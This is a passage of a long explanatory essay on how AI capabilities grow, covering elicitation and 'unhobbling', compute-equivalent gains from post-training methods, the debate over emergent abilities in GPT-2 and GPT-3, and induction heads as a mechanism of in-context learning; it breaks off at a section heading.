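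Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies the idea to everything developers do after pre-training. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes that work as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season on aerodynamics and other changes that can make the same car much faster. The comparison doesn't quite fit his view, because a better wing is a new part rather than something the car already had.

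### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the same idea "unhobbling" in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he attributes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to more computing power, better algorithms for pre-training, and unhobbling, which means fixing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using its abilities. His main example is chain of thought, which meant a model no longer had to answer a hard maths problem at once.

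His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On its set of tasks for AI agents, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI released after further training scored 20%, and by 2024 better training, tools and supporting software had raised the score to nearly 40%. All three results used the same base model, so more pre-training can't explain the difference. Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is the hardest of his three categories to quantify.

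### Converting a gain into computing power

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already tried to quantify it. They reviewed methods that people apply after pre-training and sorted them into five classes:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser;
- prompting;
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass text between copies of it;
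- solution choice, where the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one;
- better data for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

These methods help on different tests, and a five-point gain may mean far more on one test than on another. The survey therefore converts each improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute. For a model trained with compute *C*, it estimates the training compute *C*′ that a model without the method would need to match the score that the first model gets with it. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

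Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power score 40, 50 and 60 on a test, so each tenfold increase adds ten points. A new prompt lifts the smallest model from 40 to 46. Gaining those six points through training would take 10^(6/10), or about 4, units, so the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is about 4. Suppose that on a second test a tenfold increase adds only two points. The same six-point lift is then a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(6/2), or 1,000, because extra training helps much less on that test.

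Published results rarely give a whole curve, so Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model that gained more from the method than it would have from being larger. Google's PaLM came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. On one set of school maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter version more than increasing its size to 540 billion would have, which gives a gain of about 9, the ratio of the two sizes.

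| Method | Class | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts and maths; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | Prompting | From about 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Prompting | About 9 on some maths tests; over 67 on a letter puzzle | None | Up to 10 times |
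| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Scaffolding | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Solution choice | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on science and maths; over 67 on the hardest maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT's instruction tuning and RLHF | Data | Over 3,900 on raters' preferences; none on many standard tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

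Most of the methods helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and their one-time cost was usually below 1% of the cost of pre-training. The survey cites an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A method that costs 0.1% of that would need $50,000, which far more people can afford.

The individual figures are shaky, as the survey acknowledges. The 3,900 for InstructGPT is based on how much raters liked its answers, which is what its training aimed to improve. The chain-of-thought figures are probably too high, because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, leaving it weaker than it should have been for the computing power used. Repeating the estimate with Anthropic's models gave gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. On an eighth test, of maths, the larger model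 did worse than the smaller one when neither used a chain of thought, so the ratio was meaningless. Chain of thought may well have been worth a tenfold increase on some maths problems, but these results don't support a figure like that for language models in general.

### Adding and releasing

A compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the method added an ability or released one the model already had. The survey includes both kinds of method. A calculator does arithmetic that the model might be unable to do. Researchers fine-tuned a small model on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some of what it gained presumably came from those models. But when a model answers the same question fifty times and a program submits the most common answer, the program contributes no knowledge of the subject.

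A prompt can add something the model lacked, even though it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Aschenbrenner notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned a language with no presence on the internet from a dictionary and a grammar that researchers put in its prompt. The model may have had a general ability to learn languages, but it didn't already know that one. "Let's think step by step" is a much better example of releasing an existing ability, because the words contain no information about the problem.

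Another way to separate the two is to apply the same method to a network that has had no pre-training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, did this with Olmo3-7B, an openly published model, using prompts, small sets of training examples and changes to the parameters. Their best score on school maths problems was 1.1% from random parameters and 67.6% from the pre-trained ones, so most of what the model needed came from pre-training.

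Even so, this comparison doesn't show whether a model already has an ability or is just well prepared to learn it. A Spanish speaker will learn Portuguese much faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, but that doesn't mean they already knew it. The elicitation view is most convincing when the method is too brief to have taught the model much.

### What counts as already having an ability

People use at least four standards to judge whether a base model already had an ability. The strictest requires the model to succeed when simply asked. Others allow it a few worked examples, many attempts, or a little further training.

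Allowing many attempts can make the claim that a base model already had an ability almost meaningless. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Whether this counts as having the ability depends partly on whether anyone can pick out the right answer. Programmers often can, by running the code. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated many candidate programs and filtered them. A small version with a million candidates per problem beat a version trained with about 100 times as much computing power but limited to 1,000 candidates. Where nobody can check the answers, a correct one among a thousand is of little use. Researchers have since used repeated attempts to test whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability.

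Vergara-Browne and colleagues put most of these standards on one scale. They look for the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score, without counting the model's parameters toward its length. The program must include whatever the user supplies, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. The shorter the program, the more of the ability was already in the model. The researchers can't prove that a program is the shortest possible, so each length they report is an upper limit.

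Without this help, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did hardly any better. How much information the base model needed therefore depends on what score counts as having the ability. Half a kilobyte was enough for 70%, but 78% took up to 300 times as much, and nothing the researchers tried reached 90%.

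The answer also depends on the model. The base version of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, scored at most 58.4%, and reaching that score took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The whole model takes up roughly the same space, so such a program can hardly be said to have only released existing ability. After further training by the developers, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. However, that training included practice problems for the same test, so it probably added some ability as well as making existing ability easier to reach.

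The researchers say they see no principled way to choose a single program length and score as the cut-off. They also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, although a prompt of a few words can take the whole field two years to discover.

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that some evaluators report average performance, while others estimate which of a list of skills a model has mastered, and that these results aren't directly comparable. A model that solves 60% of maths problems might be unreliable at every kind of problem, or it might be reliable at arithmetic and unable to do geometry. Better prompting looks much more likely to help in the first case.

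I would therefore be wary of any claim that a base model "already had" an ability unless it specifies the score and the help the model was allowed, so that it can be tested.

### Unused ability and sudden jumps

If pre-training builds ability that nobody knows how to use, that unused ability can grow for years. Once somebody finds the right method, developers can use it immediately on existing models, without building a data centre or finishing a long training run first. Anyone can apply it to an openly published model. Several of these methods help large models more than small ones, as chain-of-thought prompting usually does, so the amount of unused ability may grow with scale.

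Aschenbrenner's growth rates allow a rough conversion of such jumps into years of progress. He estimates that computing power and better algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten together. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 9 is worth just under a year of progress, a gain of 67 slightly less than two years, and the gain of 3,900 for InstructGPT about three and a half. None of these would reach the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but people would still have very little time to react if a year's progress arrived in a week.

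He expected a larger release from letting models think for longer. He estimated that models in 2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he likened to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like working for months. In the board game Hex, an earlier study had found that about 16 times as much computing power during play could replace a tenfold increase in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times as much thinking would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times as much pre-training, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to unlock this. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, within months. Applying the Hex result to language models was speculative, but he had described the general method in advance from outside the big companies.

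Aschenbrenner also expected the economic effects to be somewhat discontinuous. Companies have to rebuild their workflows to use a mediocre AI agent, but they could give work to a very good one much as they would to a new remote employee. The very good agents might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the mediocre ones. If so, Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version is worth nearly as much would be false for AI workers, even if their abilities had grown smoothly.

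There are reasons to expect smaller surprises. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, argues that later methods are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns from combining several methods on the same task, though they lacked the data to find a ceiling. If new methods arrive often enough, they may also average out into a steady trend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, observed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that the length of tasks AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, had risen surprisingly smoothly, even though the source of the gains had probably shifted towards reinforcement learning. He thought that scaffolding, one of the things Aschenbrenner had counted on, had so far done very little for general software engineering.

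Regulators and developers still have to allow for methods that nobody has found yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the result of any test of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound, and acting before the model reaches the level that would cause concern. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests expressing this safety margin in computing power. If a regulator was worried about models trained with 100 units of computing power, and expected later methods to improve models as much as a tenfold increase in that power would, it would start watching models at 10 units.

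The elicitation view also implies that the gains from each later method should eventually run out, because a method can't release more than pre-training put into the model. Greenblatt raised as an open question whether the gains from reinforcement learning will soon stop if it only brings out what the base model already had. A reader replied that reinforcement learning had produced new abilities in AI systems long before language models, so there was little reason to assume it was now only eliciting existing ones.

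## Few-shot learning from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the dispute over emergence

In-context learning is the easiest of the three abilities to compare across model sizes, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and published scores for each. GPT-2 shows how much of the ability existed before GPT-3.

### What GPT-2 could already do

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained four models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-2. The training text was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They suspected that a large enough model would learn tasks on its own, because people often demonstrate tasks in ordinary writing. For example, some of the pages quote a French sentence and then give the English, so a model that learns to predict the English learns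 a little translation.

The results were uneven. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. People score about 89, but GPT-2 did at least as well as three of four systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 question-answer pairs. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random, though they got much worse without those letters, so the hint did affect which task the model performed. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 got 4.1% right. The smallest of the four models did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, which scores 1%. (Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14.)

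GPT-2 was also poor at translation. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, it scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. The best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. But the researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

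Radford and colleagues called all of this zero-shot, but for translation and factual questions they put example pairs in the prompt, which most researchers would now call few-shot prompting. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. That is a fair comment on quality, but GPT-2 did have a weak form of the ability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which reports a discussion among researchers, credits GPT-2 with some zero-shot ability and GPT-3 with learning more novel tasks from examples. The participants found it remarkable that more parameters and data had been enough to produce this.

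### GPT-3 at eight sizes

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers tested each model with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and several examples, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

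Since all eight GPT-3 models had the same training text, the differences between them come from size and the extra computing power that size requires. The effect of size is harder to isolate when comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, because GPT-3 also had more than ten times as much training text, about 7% of it in languages other than English, and could take in a prompt twice as long.

The full-size GPT-3 answered 14.6% of Natural Questions correctly zero-shot, 23.0% one-shot and 29.9% few-shot. Translating French into English, it scored 21.2, 33.7 and 39.2 BLEU in the same three settings. On CoQA it scored 81.5 zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot, so most of its advantage over GPT-2 on that test did not come from examples.

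| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (%) | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA, another set of factual questions (%) | 7.0 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 1.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 3.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 23.0 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
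| Removing stray symbols from a word (%) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition (%) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition (%) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.2 |

The question-answering scores rose smoothly with model size. On Natural Questions, each tenfold increase in size added roughly eight to eleven points across the whole range of models. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored more than twice as high as GPT-2 despite being slightly smaller, so part of GPT-3's advantage must have come from its training or its prompts.

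Brown and colleagues also describe translation as improving smoothly, which is true from 350 million parameters up. Below that, the Romanian score jumps from 1.3 to 20.7. Any threshold for few-shot translation is therefore at less than a quarter of GPT-2's size, and GPT-2 probably translated badly because its training data contained so little French.

Addition is very different. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than one in a hundred three-digit sums right, while the full GPT-3 got four in five. It had probably not memorised the answers, since the researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 addition problems in the training text. The jump may have been less sudden than it looks in the table, because the last step multiplies the model's size by more than thirteen, while each earlier step multiplies it by two or three. These results don't show how a 50-billion-parameter GPT-3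 would have done.

### Better at the task, or better at learning it?

Much of the jump in addition accuracy came from the largest GPT-3 model being far better at arithmetic, rather than from learning from examples. With no examples, it got 76.9% of two-digit sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5% right with fifty examples. The smaller model did better with only one example, at 73.0%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

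Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score isolates the effect of in-context learning. On Natural Questions, this difference is about 1 point for the smallest model, 3 for the next, 5 at 1.3 billion parameters, 7 at 2.7 billion, 13 at 13 billion and 15 for the full GPT-3. Gradualists should expect this pattern. Brown and colleagues say that scaling was relatively smooth on most tasks and that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size.

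The gains on two other tests look less gradual. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, few-shot prompts in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's by about 7, but raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's by 11 and larger models' by about 10. The 760-million-parameter model also gained a little, but the format only began to help consistently at slightly above GPT-2's size. On analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by less than one point and the full GPT-3's by more than eleven.

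The stray-symbol task is probably the best test in the paper. The model sees a word such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and has to write "succession". Such words are unlikely to be common in the training text, and even the full GPT-3 restored only 8.3% of them without examples, compared with 67.2% with a hundred examples. The few-shot score was already rising at 760 million parameters, and it rose faster as the models grew, without the long flat stretch seen in three-digit addition.

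### How far ahead was GPT-3?

AI Impacts would compare GPT-3 with the best earlier system of any kind on the same tasks. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 was well ahead, with 86.4% against 68.0%. On TriviaQA it scored 71.2%, against 68.0% for the best specialised system, which could also look things up in a large collection of documents. But it was about 15 points behind the best system on Natural Questions, and it scored 71.8 against 89.0 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. In most cases GPT-3 did not break the trend in the best available score, which fits the earlier estimate that it was a year or two ahead on Penn Treebank. Its generality was new, however, and nobody had a trend line for that. GPT-3 did all of the tasks with a few dozen examples or fewer, while the specialised systems usually needed thousands of training examples for each task.

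Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that because loss falls smoothly with scale, in-context learning might also improve strongly with scale, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of this hypothesis. They did not claim to have predicted which tasks GPT-3 would be able to do.

### The 2022 definition of emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered results like the addition scores from GPT-3 and several other model families. They define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, which is the usual definition. They add that the score stays near chance up to some critical size and then rises well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models, and they compare the change to a phase transition in physics.

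They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in training. Some of the points at which they judged an ability to have emerged are these:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
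| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, answering questions truthfully | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei and colleagues warn that these sizes are not fixed. On an arithmetic test where GPT-3 first beat chance at 13 billion parameters, Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion, and better training data might lower the threshold. The sizes also depend on how accurate a model must be before an ability counts as present. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the first row still got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong.

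Their best case is the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 scored at chance, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, since it processes text in only one direction. Google then trained PaLM, which also processes text in one direction, and the 540-billion-parameter version beat chance, so the earlier flat scores had not marked a limit of the method. The case shows that a score at chance is poor evidence about what a larger model will do, but it does not establish the abrupt internal change that the comparison with phase transitions implies.

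Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps large models but not small ones. Their examples include instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting.

### The scoring objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, scores such as exact match jump, while the probability a model assigns to each correct token changes smoothly and predictably across the same models.

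Suppose an answer is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all five are right, so the score is that probability raised to the fifth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

Accuracy per token rises by ten points with each row, but the exact-match score rises by 9 points, then 16, then 26. The effect is stronger when accuracy is low. Doubling accuracy per token from 0.2 to 0.4 raises exact match only from 0.03% to 1%, which looks like a flat line at zero. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

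The scores for three-digit addition give a rough check of how much of the jump exact-match scoring explains. If we treat each answer as three digits, all equally likely to be right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. It rises from about 11% at 125 million parameters, roughly what guessing would give, to 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This curve is much gentler than the original, but it still steepens. A fifty-fold increase in size added about ten points, and the next doubling added more than twenty. The calculation is crude, because some sums have four digits and one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, but it suggests that exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump without creating all of it.

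Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. They accepted that such scores can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that no one had been able to use the loss to predict the model size at which the ordinary score would rise.

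### Replies to the objection

One reply to Schaeffer is that an all-or-nothing score is often the right one, a point the computer scientist Boaz Barak has made about tasks in which every step has to be correct. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The improvement per step is gradual, but someone who wants the job done sees a useless system become useful. That jump is real for the user, though Schaeffer's argument makes it easier to forecast if somebody measures accuracy per step and knows how many steps the job takes.

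Multiple-choice results are harder for Schaeffer's side to explain, because the model picks one option and there is no string of tokens whose probabilities multiply. Wei and colleagues found emergence on several such tests. On MMLU, for example, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. GPT-3's results on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, show a similar pattern. In the hardest round, the smaller models stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, while the full GPT-3 scored about 40%. Brown and colleagues put the random error at 1.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be noise.

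Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can still hide gradual change. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 40%, its score on the question stays at zero while the probability of the right option rises from 25% to 39%, then jumps to full marks at 41%. This explains an abrupt change on one question. But a test contains many questions of different difficulty, and the right option should overtake the wrong ones at different model sizes, which would smooth the average. A long flat stretch therefore needs some further explanation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes one. As models grow, scores on some questions can fall and then rise, while scores on questions of a different difficulty rise and then fall. The two patterns can cancel out, so the average looks flat although the models are changing.

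*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted performance against pre-training loss rather than model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, as long as they shared the same training corpus, tokenization and architecture. This explains why a small model trained on more text can have an ability once thought to be limited to large models. On some tasks, performance improved only after the loss fell below a particular level, whether the scores were continuous or all-or-nothing.

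This is the most direct evidence against the view that scoring explains everything, because the threshold remained after the supposed cause was removed. It also partly answers Gwern, who had asked at what loss each ability would appear. There may be a definite answer for a given training text, but finding it requires training models on both sides of the threshold. Du and colleagues say that the trend among models with higher losses is not enough to predict the ability. Berti and colleagues add that loss can stop predicting performance altogether when the test material differs from the training text.

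### What the surveys conclude

Recent surveys disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* leans towards Schaeffer and says in the caption to one of his graphs that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" under a smooth score. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology, the social sciences and computing, says that Wei and colleagues made the idea of a phase transition in language models concrete and rigorous. This seems too generous, since their definition concerns only the shape of a graph.

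Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. One kind of remaining jump shows up when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Some runs can end up with the ability and others without it, while the average over many runs rises gradually. If this is common, a graph with one model at each size is weak evidence for either side, because a jump may come from a lucky run and a smooth average may hide abrupt changes.

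They also think the dispute has relied too much on graphs of test scores. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who study complex systems, they want evidence that a simple mechanism has formed inside the network and that it accounts for the ability. By this standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Nobody has yet applied this test to most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

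### What would settle the question of size

Few-shot learning could have appeared suddenly as models grew, even if most of the 137 abilities did not. To find out, researchers would need to fill the gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters with several models trained on the same text, and train each size more than once. They would have to measure how much the examples improve the score, rather than the few-shot score alone, on tasks with invented rules that a model is unlikely to guess without examples. They should record both exact match and the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and plot both against loss as well as size.

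If the benefit of examples grew by similar amounts with each doubling of model size, on any score, the gradualists would be right about few-shot learning. If the benefit stayed near zero and then appeared on many unrelated tasks at about the same model size, that would be strong evidence of a general threshold. If it appeared abruptly but at a different size for each task, that would fit Gwern's picture of many small switches that average out to a smooth curve, and would count against a single unlock.

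The existing results are closest to the third possibility, but they also have much in common with the first. As models grew, examples became steadily more useful on Natural Questions. They began to help consistently on LAMBADA at 2.7 billion parameters, and clearly helped on the analogy questions only at 175 billion.

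## What forms inside a network when in-context learning appears

The scores of finished models show how much examples in the prompt help at each model size, but not how the network uses them, so researchers have studied the inner workings of small transformers and tracked larger ones through training. The transformer is the architecture of GPT-2, GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. The researchers found a mechanism that forms abruptly, but early in training and in very small models.

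### How an induction head works

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. At every token, an attention head gives a weight to each token so far and copies information from those with high weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next.

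Take the text "Mr Quimby fed the cat. Mr", and treat each word as one token. Predicting "Quimby" takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. At "Quimby", it adds the information that the previous token was "Mr".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Mr" with what the first head added at each earlier token. It finds the match at "Quimby", copies that word's identity forward, and so makes "Quimby" a more likely next token.

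A single head can't do this, because it sets each attention weight by comparing only two tokens, and nothing links "Quimby" to "Mr" until an earlier head has added the information that "Quimby" followed "Mr". Ordinary one-layer models therefore have no induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred together in training, so it is a simple form of in-context learning.

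*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of this description by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In a two-layer model, he replaced the first head's weights with a rule that always picks the previous token, which recovered 99% of the performance the model lost when he removed the head. For the second head, the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered only about 65%, and matching on two tokens instead of one added another 10%. The description is therefore almost exact for the first head but leaves out some of what the induction head does.

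### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. They measured in-context learning by how much easier a text becomes to predict as it goes on, using the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the 500th.

Early in training, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15. In models with at least two layers, it then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Since loss is a negative logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token was about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The rise came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, and after 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same period.

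The training loss also has a visible bump there, a short stretch in which it falls faster than just before. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would hardly affect it, so a visible bump must come from a widespread change. They compared the models' predictions before and after the bump on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Afterwards, the models were much better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as we would expect from a mechanism that copies earlier text, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

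### Whether the heads cause the improvement

Because two changes could happen together without one causing the other, Olsson and colleagues also modified the architecture so that a head could use information about the token before each earlier token without help from another layer. One-layer models then made the jump in in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models made it sooner.

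They also removed individual heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Most transformers also have layers that process each token separately. In small models of this kind, the results are harder to interpret because removing a head can disrupt those layers.

The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies of each model and did not remove heads to test their effect. Induction heads might therefore form alongside other mechanisms that contribute more to in-context learning, for example if the model has just gained a general ability to combine heads across layers.

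Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy, which makes a broader role plausible. One head that passed the test for induction heads also helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that was due to be translated next. Another helped sort invented phrases such as "purple frog" and "June lion" into categories, with about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. But these are hand-picked cases, and predicting later tokens better is not the same as learning a task from a few examples. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute few-shot learning to a different set of heads, called function vector heads.

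### Why the jump does not separate GPT-3 from GPT-2

After the jump, a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same in-context learning score. The larger model predicted every part of the text better, but gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. In a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports a likely induction head in the full-size GPT-2.

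If induction heads formed in GPT-3 at about the same point in training as in Anthropic's models, even the smallest version had them within the first 2% of its 300 billion training tokens. Yet on Natural Questions, examples in the prompt helped the smallest version only slightly and the full GPT-3 a great deal. Induction heads may be necessary for the larger gain, but if both models had them, their presence can't explain the difference.

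The largest GPT-3 model could have gone through a later abrupt change of its own. But an abrupt change within a single training run is not evidence that GPT-3 crossed a threshold GPT-2 had not.

### What the training data has to contain

The architecture alone doesn't produce in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth that the model had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In many sequences, it could also copy the label from a matching image among the eight.

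The researchers then tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the answer could be found only in the prompt. To test memorisation, they showed it familiar characters with no match in the prompt.

In-context learning was stronger when the same character appeared several times within a sequence, a property called burstiness. It also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, and when a character could have different labels in different sequences. Unexpectedly, more variation between drawings of the same character helped too, because it hampered memorising more than it hampered copying. Ordinary text has similar properties. An unusual name may be absent from most documents but appear twenty times in one, and many words change meaning with context.

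Most of these models were good at only one of the two strategies. They managed both when the *k*th most common character appeared about 1/*k* times as often as the most common one, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow in many languages. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn in context even with the same data and number of parameters. In-context learning therefore had at least two causes, the transformer and the kind of data, and neither was enough alone.

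In-context learning can also disappear after it emerges. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on nearly the same task for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then fell as the models slowly switched to memorised labels, while the training loss kept falling. Deeper models were no less likely to lose the ability. Penalising large parameters seemed to prevent the decline, and using more characters or a moderately skewed distribution delayed it.

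These models were small and could solve their task completely by memorising. Web text is far more varied, so a language model may finish training long before anything similar happens. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can lose an ability it has gained while its loss is still falling.

### Predicting when the heads form

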